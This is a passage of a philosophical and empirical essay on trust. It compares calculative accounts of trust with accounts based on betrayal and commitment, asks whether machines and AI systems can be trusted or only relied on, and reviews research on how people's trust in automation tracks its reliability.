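Nickel and Vaesen imagine Q, who runs a protest group under a repressive government and is deciding whether to invite Ron. If he is loyal, the group gains a useful member, but if he informs on her, she goes to prison. The calculative view explains well why she finds trust so hard to justify, because a very large L pushes the threshold close to 1. The danger also lowers p. Ron risks prison himself, which gives him more reason to let her down, and the police may have sent him. Someone who estimates p from how people behave in safer countries will therefore be too optimistic, even if they use a larger L.

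In the political theorist Russell Hardin's narrower version of the calculative view, Q trusts Ron when she believes that he counts her interests among his own, or "encapsulates" them. She might believe this because Ron hopes to go on working with her, because he would suffer if he failed her, or because he is fair and law-abiding. A lift company that wants to renew its maintenance contract has such a reason to look after its passengers. A lift has no interests, so Hardin's account seems to fit the company but not the machine.

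Some such restriction is necessary. In the chapter *The Value of Trust*, Simpson (2023) points out that you can confidently predict that your worst enemy will take every chance to expose your faults, without trusting them. Gambetta could reply that the enemy's behaviour harms you. But suppose a politician knows that her rival's attacks always win her sympathy, and plans her campaign around the next one. The rival's behaviour is useful to her and extremely probable, and in a sense she cooperates with it, but she does not trust her rival. This refutes the simple claim that trust is a high probability of useful behaviour. Hardin avoids the objection only by specifying what the belief must be about.

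### The client who checks everything

Nickel and Vaesen return to the client hiring a dredging company and imagine her estimating the risk as thoroughly as anyone could. She studies the history of every dredging job in the region and masters the science of the company's methods. She also insures herself against its mistakes and plans how to monitor each stage of the work.

On the calculative view, she now has ideal grounds for trust. If insurance cuts her possible loss from 99 to 9, the threshold falls from 0.99 to 0.9, and monitoring makes the company more likely to perform. Nickel and Vaesen think most of us would instead say that someone who has taken all these steps does not fully trust the company, or no longer needs to. They conclude that people's characteristic reasons for trust differ from the reasons they get from evaluating risk, and that the two partly exclude each other.

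The client's precautions don't all support this equally well. Insurance reduces how much trust she needs, which is what the fall from 0.99 to 0.9 expresses, but it need not change her opinion of the company. Monitoring is more awkward for the calculative view, because it raises her estimate that the company will do the job properly without making the company more trustworthy or increasing her trust. An armed guard would have the same effect. Investigation hardly excludes trust, because a careful client learns that a company is competent by reading its record. The philosopher Annette Baier allowed for this. On the sort of view she started, close scrutiny is appropriate while people are establishing trust, and surveillance that never stops is a sign that they have not managed it.

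Nickel and Vaesen report experiments by Linda Molm and colleagues in which some participants exchanged benefits under binding agreements, while others did each other favours without knowing whether they would get anything back. Participants' reported trust in their partners developed more readily in the riskier exchanges. Someone who sees trust as a calculated bet could accept this result, because a partner who keeps a binding agreement gives little evidence of what she would do without one. But they would have to admit that trust follows the probability that she performs when free not to, rather than the probability relevant to the deal, which is that she performs under the agreement.

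If placing trust is placing a bet, people who dislike risk should trust less. Avner Ben-Ner and Freyr Halldorsson tested this in 2010 by comparing several measures of attitude to risk with several measures of trust, including behaviour in the investment game. They found no correlation between any of the risk measures and any of the trust measures, although gender and personality did predict trusting behaviour. This is evidence against the view that trusting is betting, but much weaker evidence against the view that trust rests on an estimate of how honest others are, since a cautious person and a gambler can agree on that estimate. The lack of correlation may also mean only that the measures were poor.

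### Williamson's proposal to drop the word

The economist Oliver Williamson accepted the calculation but objected to calling it trust. In *Calculativeness, Trust, and Economic Organization*, Williamson (1993) argued that Hambros made the loan because it knew the shipowner better than other banks did and had the best prospect of his future business. In his view, Coleman added nothing to this explanation by saying that the banker trusted the shipowner. He wrote that talk of trust in commerce is "redundant at best and can be misleading", because it suggests something other than calculation, which would mislead only the naive. Williamson reserved the word for family, friends and lovers, who do not monitor each other, readily forgive lapses and treat the relationship as a whole.

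Cohen agrees that the word "trust" is redundant if trust is only a favourable estimate or a bet. He adds that how somebody arrived at the estimate makes no difference. By Gambetta's definition, a banker who lent on a gut feeling would still be acting only on a probability. But Cohen separates what trust is from why a person trusts. In his account, to trust is to rely on another's commitment, and somebody can decide to do that after a thorough calculation.

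He imagines a firm that does without a contract to save money. The firm is betting if it relies only on its supplier's wish for profit, but trusting if it relies at least partly on the supplier's promise, although an outsider would see the same deal. If the goods fail to arrive and the supplier has no good excuse, the firm that relied on a promise has a moral complaint as well as a loss, whereas a gambler whose horse comes second has only the loss.

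This is a serious objection to equating trust with probability. An estimate of 0.95 can still be correct when the one-in-twenty outcome occurs, so it cannot explain why a person may feel betrayed. Whether anyone can have such a complaint against a machine is a separate question.

Cohen also observes that Williamson never worked out the banker's expected return. Williamson assumed that economic reasoning explains what people do in business, then found a case that could plausibly fit. He also thought that a calculating party relies on another only when safeguards have removed its vulnerability, which leaves no room for trust. Harvey James gives a different reply from Cohen's in *You can have your trust and calculativeness, too* (2014). He argues that somebody can calculate and still be open to betrayal, because calculation deals with risk but leaves uncertainty. For example, the poker player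 who allows 0.05 for a stacked deck has calculated, but she will still be badly exposed if the dealer is worse than she thinks.

Williamson's view is compatible with the way engineers decide. He would have a banker estimate the chance of repayment, compare it with the stakes, and then decide whether to lend. Someone who believes in risk estimates would have a tenant choose a lift in the same way. If Williamson is right, trust is different from risk-taking, but people in business don't need trust to decide which risks to take.

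### One probability, several beliefs

Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, also accept Williamson's conditional claim that if trust were only a probability, we could do without it, but they deny that trust is only a probability. Their example is a father whose daughter is out with a boy from his son's school. The father asks his son about the boy's upbringing, character and morals, not for the probability that the boy will harm her, and he knows without being told that the colour of the boy's car is irrelevant. A theory that starts with a probability cannot explain why some information should change it and other information should not.

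They build the number from beliefs instead. Their degree of trust is a product:

degree of trust = belief in opportunity × belief in ability × belief in willingness

Opportunity covers the circumstances, such as resources and obstacles. Willingness is itself a product, of the belief that the other party intends to act and the belief that they will persist. Suppose a client has these degrees of belief about three dredging companies:

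| Company | Opportunity | Ability | Willingness | Product | What might help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.63 | Waiting for calmer weather |
| B | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.63 | Training or better equipment |
| C | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.63 | A penalty for late work |

If the client knew only the 0.63, she would not know what to do about any of the companies. She might penalise a company for the weather, or train one that already knows how to dredge but is unwilling to. Castelfranchi and Falcone call her confidence in a company's own ability and willingness *internal* trust, and they think this is what we usually mean by trusting someone. We might say of company A that we trust it completely but the job is impossible.

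A defender of probability can accept much of this. Besides the overall chance of success, a careful estimator can work out the chance given better weather, given training and given a penalty, and those estimates will differ between the companies as the table suggests. The example therefore shows that the probability has several sources and that a report giving only the total omits what the client most needs, but it does not show that trust is something other than a set of probabilities.

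Castelfranchi and Falcone also claim that people may decide differently even when the overall probability and risk are the same, for example by hiring A but refusing C. If the client refuses C because being cheated would hurt more than being rained off, her loss L is larger for C, and the formula still describes her choice. The formula fails to describe her choice if she refuses C even though she expects the two failures to be equally bad in every respect. Castelfranchi and Falcone report no experiment, so their argument that such people exist rests on how plausible their examples are.

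Multiplying the beliefs, as they do, has its own weakness because it assumes the beliefs are independent. A company in financial trouble may both let its equipment decay and start cutting corners, so ability and willingness fail together. Assuming independence was too optimistic for redundant control channels, but here it is too pessimistic. Success requires all the factors, so if they tend to occur together, multiplying them makes the company look worse than it is. With ability and willingness at 0.8 each, the probability of having both is 0.64 if they are independent, but 0.8 when the same solvent companies have both.

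Their model also includes a limit that Coleman's rule, L/(G + L), lacks. Some people will not accept a possible damage above a certain size, however unlikely it is or large the reward. Under Coleman's rule, every bet becomes worth taking at some combination of better odds and a bigger prize. A person with a fixed limit rejects that rule, even if she agrees with everyone else about the probability.

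### Trust that sets calculation aside

Most lift passengers don't seem to calculate anything, and the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann thought trust makes this unnecessary. Modern life can go wrong in more ways than anyone could assess, and trust reduces that complexity by letting people rely on others without assessing the risk themselves. A passenger who trusts the lift can ride it to work without considering the brake, the cable, the controller and the character of the mechanic every morning.

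Guido Möllering called trust a leap of faith, in which people partly suspend their reckoning of benefits and risks. One of his examples is patients who choose to have an operation. Nickel and Vaesen quote a related idea from J. David Lewis and Andrew Weigert, that to trust is "to live as if certain rationally possible futures will not occur". On this view, a lift passenger leaves the possibility of a fall out of her deliberation altogether, rather than giving it a low probability.

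The management scholars T. K. Das and Bing-Sheng Teng reply that people who seem to trust by default have made unconscious calculations about the goodwill and competence of others. Defenders of the calculation view need this reply to account for the passenger who never noticed making an estimate. But it could explain any behaviour, since her hidden estimate can be called high enough if she takes the lift and too low if she takes the stairs.

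The reply can be made testable. If the passenger starts using the stairs after a violent jolt, her reliance responds to evidence, but a habit can do that without any estimate. For Das and Teng's view to hold, her willingness to rely would have to change with the stakes as well as the odds, roughly as L/(G + L) does. Nickel and Vaesen cite a study by Catherine Eckel and Rick Wilson in which decisions to trust did not seem to depend on information about risk, and they say the wider evidence is ambivalent about whether people rely less as perceived risk rises. Luhmann and Möllering therefore have a good case against the claim that everyone who trusts is calculating, but a weaker one against the claim that an estimate is always present.

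The calculated-bet view can also account for cases in which people seem to trust against the odds. In one, which Simpson takes from the philosopher Richard Holton, a shopkeeper puts a man convicted of petty theft in charge of the till. She isn't sure that he won't steal, but he will never find a place in society again if everybody judges him by his record. Suppose a theft would cost her 100, and she values having an honest assistant and helping the man regain his place in society at 300 in total. She can then sensibly take him on if the probability p that he stays honest is above 0.25, even if she thinks he will probably steal. Trusting him may also make him more honest, in which case p should be the probability that he stays honest given that she hands him the till.

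The formula can therefore cover the shopkeeper, provided that G includes everything she cares about. The drawback is that she then counts as "trusting" a man she expects to rob her. Faulkner notes in *The Practical Rationality of Trust* that "trusting" can describe an attitude or an action. The shopkeeper clearly performs the action, but it is less clear that she has the attitude.

### Whether the other is trustworthy

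Hieronymi's (2008) argument implies that the shopkeeper does not fully trust the man. In *The Reasons of Trust*, she grants that trust can be useful, valuable or even required, but denies that these are our reasons for trusting a particular person to do a particular thing. Those reasons concern whether the person is trustworthy in the matter at hand. The more someone has to rely on other kinds of reasons, the less she trusts. The shopkeeper's hope for the man's future is an admirable reason for giving him the till, but by this standard, the more her decision depends on that hope, the less she trusts him.

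Nickel and Vaesen compare trust with belief. Someone who believes that it is raining has settled the question of whether it is raining, and a prize for believing it does not help to settle that question. Similarly, someone who trusts another person has settled the question of whether that person is trustworthy. If Hieronymi is right, a leap that ignores this question is not really trust, however comfortable it feels, so her objection counts against Möllering.

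Trust and willingness to bet must be different things, because a change in the stakes alone can alter willingness to bet while leaving trust as it was. Suppose a truster puts the probability p that the other party will prove trustworthy at 0.95, when the possible gain G is 1 and the possible loss L is 99. She should bet only if p exceeds L/(G + L), which is 0.99, so she rightly refuses. If the gain rises to 11, the threshold drops to 99/110, or 0.9, and she should accept. Yet she has learned nothing new about the other party, and nobody would say that the money had made him more trustworthy.

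Gambetta's estimate does better, since a larger prize does not change p. A defender could also answer the case of the monitored company by defining the probability more narrowly, as the chance that the other party would perform through its own ability and goodwill if nobody were watching. This is close to what Castelfranchi and Falcone call internal trust, and it answers something like Hieronymi's question. But it leaves out a betrayed person's complaint, which Cohen explains by a broken commitment.

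Simpson doubts that trust is a single attitude. A two-year-old trusts her father to bring breakfast without holding him to any moral standard, while business rivals who agree to fix prices may trust one another through calculation alone, without affection. If he is right, the calculative account is correct about one kind of trust and wrong only as a description of every kind.

Simpson instead asks what reasons people should base their trust on, and finds two kinds. Trust is useful when it leads us to rely on people who will do what we need, and for that it has to follow the evidence. Trust also expresses respect. If you ask a stranger the way to the station, thank her and then ask the man beside her the same question, you have insulted her, even if it was sensible to check. The two kinds of reason can conflict, as when a friend denies an accusation that strong evidence supports. Simpson argues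 that trust should normally follow the evidence, and that the main exception is when trust is being repaired after a betrayal. He also thinks that where people are generally trustworthy, it is rational to start by trusting them and to stop when there is reason to.

That thesis keeps much of what made the calculative view attractive without equating trust with a number. Testing a lift is no insult, and passengers care above all about arriving safely, so evidence should govern their trust in its makers. But evidence of trustworthiness includes more than a performance record. If a tenant learns that her lift company reported a fault nobody else had noticed, she has a reason to trust the company, even though the report adds a failure to the log.

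## Whether a machine can be trusted or only relied on

Many philosophers separate trust from reliance by whether a failure can be a betrayal. A tenant may feel betrayed by a lift company that concealed a fault. If the lift itself sticks between floors, she may be frightened and furious, but "betrayed" seems the wrong word. These philosophers conclude that nobody can trust a lift, and that a passenger who says she does is either speaking loosely or thinking of the people responsible for it.

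### Disappointment and betrayal

The test for distinguishing trust from reliance comes from Baier and Holton. In Holton's version, as Nickel (2011) describes it in *Trust in Technological Systems*, we can feel betrayed by a person who breaks our trust but only disappointed by a machine that fails us. Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, gives everyday examples of mere disappointment, including a computer that will not turn on, a lift that is out of order, and a dog that tears up the couch when left alone at home.

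We can also rely on people without trusting them, so the test does not simply divide people from things. Viehoff (2023), in *Making Trust Safe for AI?*, recalls Baier's example of Immanuel Kant, who took his daily walk so punctually that the people of Königsberg supposedly relied on it. If Kant had stayed at home one day, some of them might have been late, but he had promised them nothing. Ryan uses an example from the philosopher Nancy Potter, in which a sexist employer treats the women who work for him well only because he fears legal sanctions. If they know this, they can rely on him, but he cannot betray them, because they never trusted him.

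Kant's neighbours only predicted what he would do. A tenant who has paid for a monthly brake inspection and trusts the company to do it both counts on the inspection and holds the company to it. She can still hold the company to it if she predicts that it will skip the inspection, and her complaint is just as valid if she turns out to be right. A run of missed inspections should lower her estimate that the next one will happen, but it does not reduce what the company owes her.

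Feeling betrayed is a crude test of whether someone trusted something or only relied on it. Viehoff says that he feels slightly annoyed when a student he trusted to attend an online office hour doesn't appear, and that calling this betrayal would be far too strong. The test also can't depend on what people happen to feel, since some feel betrayed by their cars. Its defenders have to say that feeling betrayed is a *fitting* response to broken trust, but never to a machine's failure.

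### The argument that machines can only be relied on

Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023), in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, reject the argument against trusting machines, but they set it out clearly:

1. Something is trustworthy only if it has the right motives or goodwill towards the person relying on it, or keeps moral obligations to her.
2. AI systems have no motives, goodwill or moral obligations.
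3. Therefore AI systems cannot be trustworthy.

If machines can only be relied on, not trusted, then AI systems can be neither trustworthy nor untrustworthy. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who sat on the expert group that wrote the European Commission's guidelines for trustworthy AI, called the idea behind them "conceptual nonsense".

Ryan defends the first premise by comparing three kinds of account of trust. On affective accounts, such as Jones's, the trusted party must be moved by the thought that someone is counting on them. On normative accounts, they ought to do what they are trusted to do, and deserve blame if they fail without good reason. Rational accounts treat trust as a calculated bet and require no particular motive. An AI system could meet the conditions of a rational account, but Ryan denies that such an account describes trust, because it leaves no way to distinguish betrayal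 from disappointment. He also cites the philosopher Onora O'Neill's point that we expect competent people with the same evidence to agree about how reliable someone is, but do not expect them to place their trust in the same way.

Philip Nickel, Maarten Franssen and Peter Kroes had similarly complained in 2010 that rational accounts cannot explain why blame is appropriate after a malevolent breach of trust (reported in Durán and Pozzi, *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, 2025). They concluded that any usable notion of trustworthy technology would have to differ considerably from trustworthiness between people.

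For the second premise, Ryan argues that a programmer can make a machine imitate concern, but nothing matters to the machine. He discusses a story in which Herman Tavani imagines owning a driverless car with a humanlike robot chauffeur. Tavani's wife needs to get to hospital, so he orders the robot to drive through a red light. It refuses, and resists when he tries to take over. Tavani would feel let down, but he concedes that it would be unfair to accuse the robot of betrayal, because its program left it no alternative.

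"Trustworthy technology" can then mean only reliable technology, or technology whose makers and operators are trustworthy. Ryan recommends saying "reliable AI" instead.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and the second premise is hard to dispute for the systems that Ryan and Zanotti and colleagues have in mind. Some philosophers try to weaken that premise. Durán and Pozzi describe an argument that starts from a Berlin door key, which a person can remove from the lock only by locking the door. The key helps to enforce a rule, so in a minimal sense it is an agent, and an AI system could be one too. But it makes no sense to ask the key to justify itself, so this kind of agency does not give a betrayed person anyone to complain to.

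The first premise is more doubtful. Ryan rejects the rational account because it does not allow for betrayal. That is a good reason only for someone who already agrees that trust must be open to betrayal, and a person who thinks she trusts her lift does not agree.

Ryan also has a practical argument that does not depend on definitions. If people call AI trustworthy, a manufacturer whose driverless car crashes because of a fault in its decision-making may find it easier to blame the car's autonomy. The danger is real, but it is unclear how much the word "trustworthy" adds to it. Viehoff cites findings by Malle and Ullman that people who think they can assess AI in terms of trust are no more likely to hold it fully morally responsible. A manufacturer can also avoid blame by talking about reliability, for instance by calling the crash the one failure in a million that it had allowed for.

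### Ropes, coins and things we stop questioning

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen thinks ordinary speakers are right to say they trust things. In his account, as Viehoff presents it, trusting something means relying on it with an unquestioning attitude. A person with this attitude is disposed to accept at once that the thing will do what she needs and to deflect questions about whether it will. A climber can have this attitude toward her rope, and we all have it toward the ground. A passenger who has never thought about how often lifts fail trusts her lift in this sense, but an inspector who rides it while listening for odd noises relies on it without trust.

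Nguyen's account explains why such trust is both valuable and dangerous. Nobody could finish a climb while reconsidering every piece of equipment at every move, but a climber who has stopped questioning her rope may not notice that it is fraying. Failures of this trust can also feel worse than disappointment. In Viehoff's example, a violinist who had treated her bow almost as part of herself is horrified when it fails during a concert.

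A drawback of the account is that it reclassifies some familiar cases. On this account, the people of Königsberg trusted Kant if they stopped wondering whether he would appear, even though he owed them nothing. Conversely, someone who keeps checking no longer counts as trusting, although the philosopher Emma Gordon has described people who seem to do both. Durán and Pozzi raise a related difficulty for a view on which trusting an AI system means relying on it without monitoring it. They see no reason why reliance should require constant checking. Most people climb a staircase without inspecting each step, and it seems excessive to say that they therefore trust it.

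Nickel identifies another attitude between predicting what a machine will do and holding a person to a promise. He observes that people get angry when a car won't start. If they had only predicted that it would probably start, the failure should puzzle them or make them revise their estimate, since a likely event can still fail to happen. Nickel argues that they get angry because they feel entitled to the car's performance. It is supposed to start, because that is what it is for. Similarly, frustration makes sense when a vending machine refuses a good coin, because a coin is meant to work as money, but a gambler who bet on heads has no grounds for anger at the coin when it lands tails.

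This "supposed to" is more than a prediction but less than a moral claim on the machine or its makers. Nickel says we trust a machine when we think it likely enough to perform that it is worth relying on, and feel entitled to that performance. He admits he has shown only that people have this attitude, not that it is ultimately justified. Even so, his account casts doubt on the choice Ryan offers between predicting how a machine will behave and treating it as a responsible agent. A passenger can judge that a lift *ought* to stop level with the floor without thinking it has motives.

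### What the word is good for

Zanotti and colleagues want to keep the expression "trustworthy AI" because reliability doesn't cover everything people need to know about a system. They discuss programs that detect skin cancer, some of which match or outperform doctors in tests. Several of these programs performed significantly worse on dark skin. The programs are also too opaque for anyone to reconstruct how they reached a diagnosis, and it may be unclear who is responsible for a wrong one.

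The first of these defects is already a failure of reliability in the engineers' sense, because the stated conditions include which patients the program will examine. A test on mostly light-skinned patients doesn't establish a failure rate for patients with darker skin. Who is accountable for a mistake is a separate question, which a failure rate can't settle however carefully the testers state the conditions.

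Zanotti and colleagues accept that AI systems lack goodwill, and propose two notions of trust, one for people and one for AI, with a shared core. In both, the truster is vulnerable and needs reliability as well as some further assurance. That assurance comes from motives or obligations when the trusted party is a person, and from features such as fairness, transparency and human oversight when it is an AI system. One might object that this turns "trustworthy" into a label for a list of good qualities, and that another word would do as well. They admit that another word is possible, but think the similarities justify keeping this one.

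Viehoff has another reason for keeping a wider concept of trust that includes machines. If trust does not apply to machines, neither does distrust, and the only negative attitude left is to decide not to rely on them, which is little use to someone who has no choice. On the wider concept, a person can distrust a system while using it, meaning she keeps questioning whether it will work and checks it when she can. Viehoff thinks people need to be able to feel and express such distrust towards technology that large companies impose on them, and that this benefit may outweigh the risk of making them gullible. He grants that the balance is partly an empirical matter.

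One of Nickel's examples shows how easily people overlook such distrust. The United Arab Emirates introduced electronic voting for an electoral college of several thousand citizens appointed by the rulers' courts. A paper on the system suggested that perhaps the clearest sign of voters' trust was that nobody had asked for a recount or recorded any fraud. Nickel points out that the paper never considers how citizens who were not allowed to vote felt about the system. They could not refuse to rely on it, so their silence was not evidence that they trusted it.

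A defender of the narrow concept can reply that those citizens were free to distrust the officials who ran the election, and that the officials are the proper object of distrust. This reply works well when there are identifiable people to distrust, but less well when someone has learned from experience that a system makes mistakes and does not know whether its designers, its operators or the suppliers of its data are to blame.

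### Whether a reliable process is enough

Durán and Pozzi divide trust into reliance and an "extra factor", such as goodwill or commitment, and ask what could justify each when the trusted party is an AI system. The usual justification for reliance is transparency, the idea that we should believe an output if we can see how the system produced it. When the system is complex, seeing this usually takes a second program to explain the first. But the second program may also be biased or wrong, and checking it may require a third.

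They favour *computational reliabilism* instead, the view that we are justified in believing an output if it comes from a process that gives scientifically valuable outputs more often than not, even if nobody can see how the process works. Evidence that a process is reliable comes from technical testing, the science built into the system and its data, and scrutiny by other scientists. Their example is a BenevolentAI system that identified the drug baricitinib as a possible treatment for COVID-19. Other researchers warned that the drug might increase herpes infections in some patients, and the team agreed to be cautious about recommending it for them. That debate helped to establish how far anyone should believe the system, although it revealed nothing about its inner workings.

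Durán and Pozzi acknowledge two weaknesses in this definition. If an assessor has only a few of the relevant kinds of evidence, those few will count for too much. A system also remains reliable under the definition after it tells a cancer patient that he is healthy. The second problem is serious because "more often than not" is a low standard. A process with a success rate of 0.6 could meet it and still be useless to someone who has 1 to gain and 99 to lose, and who therefore needs a rate above 0.99.

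They argue that reliability is not enough for trust, using the example of a program that classifies people as criminals from photographs of their faces, with a reported accuracy of 95 per cent. They call the program reliable but say that nobody should trust it, because a judge who sent someone to prison for the shape of his nose would violate that person's rights. But the judge should not *rely* on the program either, whether or not she trusts it, so the example may instead show that a high success rate does not settle whether to rely on something.

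### The engineers who stand behind a bridge

If the extra factor cannot be in the machine, it may be in the people who made it. The Quebec Bridge collapsed during construction in 1907, killing dozens of workers. Nickel recounts that people largely blamed the bridge's consulting engineer, Theodore Cooper. He had extended a type of cantilever design beyond its earlier uses without enough testing, and was out of touch with the people on site who could see the structure straining. According to one account, the collapse seriously damaged public confidence in the whole engineering profession. After a second disaster at the same site, Canadian engineers adopted a ceremony that many still go through, pledging responsibility to society and receiving a ring as a reminder.

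A bridge collapse can damage confidence in the engineering profession, which would be odd if people had only relied on the steel. Nickel describes engineers as "standing behind" what they build, much as a director and an author stay off stage but take most of the responsibility for a play. The user relies on the bridge directly and trusts the engineers through it. Today, other people usually stand behind the bridge too. After the Volkswagen emissions scandal and the bridge collapse in Genoa, people seem to have distrusted companies and government overseers as well as engineers, or instead of them.

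Nickel does not think trust in engineers fully explains trust in machines. He holds that we can trust someone to do something only if we could be relying on them to do it. When he turns the key in his Honda, he relies on the ignition to fire. Honda's employees made a car whose ignition fires, which is a different act from firing it. He also objects that engineers are responsible for buses and bannisters too, so their role cannot explain why people talk of trust especially when a machine takes over skilled human work.

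The ignition argument shows that trusting Honda is not the same as trusting the car. The driver can still be right to trust Honda, because she also relies on its employees to have designed and tested the ignition carefully, which is work they did themselves. The objection about bannisters is not a problem for Ryan, who thinks there is nothing special about automation to explain. Durán and Pozzi add a difficulty that applies more to AI than to bridges. If a system keeps learning in use, its engineers may not be able to foresee what it will do, so it is less clear what a user can trust them to have ensured.

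Nickel also considers whether human cues make automation special. Researchers have advised designers to make automated systems more polite, and even to consider the chin shape of an on-screen character, so that it looks trustworthy. Such features may win people's trust without making the system more competent. He gives more weight to automated systems' ability to represent the world and draw inferences. When IBM's Watson answers a question, we can ask whether it understood the question correctly, as we would with a human speaker. Nickel concludes that the engineers, the human cues and these abilities together make it reasonable to speak of trust in complex automation, though in a thinner sense than trust in a person.

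### Two conditions for warranted trust

Even if people can trust an automated system, they may be wrong to. Nickel proposes that a user's trust in a system to do a task is warranted if and only if it meets two conditions, which he offers as hypotheses for discussion:

- **Hypothetical transparency.** If the user knew the reasons that influenced the system in the task and reflected on them rationally, she would recognise them as relevant and strong from the standpoint of her own interests.
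- **Internal adequacy.** She has seen the system do the task adequately, or has other good support for expecting that it can, such as the judgement of her peers or a commitment by its makers to take her interests into account.

His example is a recruiter whose department starts using AI to pick out promising candidates from hundreds or thousands of job applications. She cares about fairness and diversity, and the software ignores each applicant's sex, age and name.

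She can meet the internal adequacy condition before using the software if a colleague she trusts reports that it has improved the quality and diversity of candidates. Nickel does not specify how much support is enough. Suppose she rereads 60 rejected applications, chosen at random, and finds none that she would have shortlisted. By the 3/n rule, she can say with 95 per cent confidence that at most one in twenty of the software's rejections is wrong. If it has rejected 2,000 people, up to 100 of those rejections could still be mistakes. Baier would not have made such support a general requirement, because children are often right to trust without any. Nickel requires it of adults, especially professionals.

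Nickel argues, following Plato, that the recruiter needs reasons even if the software is good, because a true belief without good reasons is easily lost. A user may trust a social network with her private details only because her friends have had no trouble with it. If a friend then exposes her own details by mistake and blames the software, the user may lose that trust. Her trust would be more secure if she also knew that an independent body had checked the site's privacy standards. The recruiter's trust is similarly insecure if it rests only on her colleague's word.

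The transparency condition is harder to check, because it depends on what she *would* think if she knew how the software worked. If she believes that fairness requires affirmative action, which means taking some account of applicants' sex or background, then software that ignores these things works against her values. Her trust would be unwarranted even if the software followed its specification on every application and her colleague's praise was sincere, and she might never find out. Nickel infers that engineers must not deceive users about the grounds for trust, and may have to inform them about how a system reaches its decisions.

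Nickel's wording leaves a gap because the applicants, who have the most to lose from the software, are not its users. A recruiter who did not care about fairness could examine a discriminatory program, find its reasons relevant and strong given her own interests, and meet both conditions. Nickel's explanation of the transparency condition would exclude her, because it mentions the reasons a user has *or should have*, but the condition itself refers only to the user's interests.

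## How closely people's reliance follows a system's measured reliability

Nickel's recruiter should have good support for thinking that her software works before she trusts it. Psychologists have studied for decades how people actually come to trust machines, and their experiments only partly support the claim that trust rises and falls with reliability. People do notice whether a system works, but other things influence them too, and their opinion of a system is often a poor predictor of how they will use it.

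### Trust that matches the machine

Much of this research uses Lee and See's definition of trust from *Trust in automation* (2004), "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. The agent can be a machine or a person, so the definition avoids the dispute about whether a machine can betray anyone.

In their account, beliefs about a system lead to trust, which is an attitude. Trust leads to an intention to rely on the system, and that intention leads to reliance, which is a behaviour, unless something prevents it. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, but have no time to switch it on, or find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves.

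Trust is well *calibrated* when it matches what the system can do. Lee and See illustrate overtrust with the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose automated navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. They illustrate too little trust with paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

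A person can be well calibrated on average and still judge badly. Lee and See say that her trust has low resolution if it hardly changes between a poor system and an excellent one. They say it lacks specificity if she trusts a car's automation as much in fog as in sunshine, or trusts its steering because its brakes are good.

Calibration is hard to measure because trust and reliability have no common scale. Researchers usually ask people to rate their trust from 1 to 7, and nobody knows what failure rate a 6 corresponds to. Someone might give the top rating both to a system that fails once in 1,000 uses and to one that fails once in a million. She will seldom be able to tell from experience which is more reliable, because even the first system has about a 74 per cent chance of working 300 times in a row.

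### What shapes trust besides performance

Kevin Hoff and Masooda Bashir reviewed the experimental evidence in 2015 and grouped the influences on trust into the person's disposition, the situation, and what she has learned about the system. A system's performance is only part of what she learns. Its appearance and politeness can also affect her trust, even if they don't affect how often it fails. An overloaded operator may also hand a task to a machine she has doubts about because she cannot do everything herself.

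*Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (Visser, Peters and colleagues, 2023) surveys studies on trust in AI and concludes that a model's trustworthiness influences people's trust but does not fully determine it. People often trust untrustworthy models, and no model is so good that everyone will trust it.

In a 1993 experiment described by Lee and See, Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman used a questionnaire to measure how complacent people were about automation. Surprisingly, when the automation's reliability stayed constant, people with high complacency scores detected 53.4 per cent of its failures, while those with low scores detected only 18.7 per cent. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a system can do. Studies of trust between people have similarly found that those who trust readily are better at predicting who is trustworthy,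 but Lee and See say their suggestion needs more research.

### Asking people and watching them

Researchers can measure trust by asking people to rate a statement such as "I trust the agent" or by watching what they do. According to *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, common behavioural measures are how much people use an aid and how often they change their judgement when it contradicts them. For a Level 3 car, which drives itself in some conditions but may ask the driver to take over, *How Can I Trust You?* treats it as reliance when drivers leave the automation on and watch the road less.

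The guide *Measurement of Trust in Automation* points out that behaviour is practical to measure because a computer can log every use without interrupting anyone, which gives far more data than an occasional questionnaire. But reliance can be completely passive. A driver who leaves the automation on for an hour may be trusting it the whole time, or she may have decided to use it at the start of the journey and not thought about it since.

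Agreement with a system is also weak evidence of reliance, because people often had the same answer before they saw the system's. Suppose a woman answers 100 questions before seeing a computer's answers, and the two agree on 70. She then switches to the computer's answer on 15 of the other 30. She ends up agreeing with the computer on 85 per cent of the questions, but she switched in only half of the cases where they disagreed. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) measures reliance by this second figure, which it calls the switch rate.

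Even when trust and reliance are measured well, they can differ for sensible reasons. Visser and colleagues cite a 1994 experiment by Lee and Moray in which operators did not use automation if they trusted it less than they trusted themselves. A skilled operator may therefore rate a system highly and rarely use it. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier studies which found that people may also accept AI advice despite reservations about the system. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, lists trust, the automation's accuracy, the difficulty of the task and prior experience as influences on how much people depend on automation that is always present.

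Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that had measured both. The correlation across people was "quite low" on average, so those who trust automation more do not necessarily depend on it more. *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* describes a study in which people gave an answer both before and after seeing the automation's recommendation. The automation became more reliable over the session for one group and less reliable for the other. Unexpectedly, people's dependence on it rose and fell accordingly, but their trust ratings did not change. With only the questionnaire, the researchers might have concluded that nobody had noticed the change in reliability.

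### An adviser who is right 80 times in 100

Even if a person's reliance matches a system's reliability on average, she may be relying on it in the wrong cases. Imagine an adviser who answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. A user who has heard about this record decides to accept 80 of the answers and reverse the other 20. If she chooses which to accept at random, the expected number of errors she accepts is

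100 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 16

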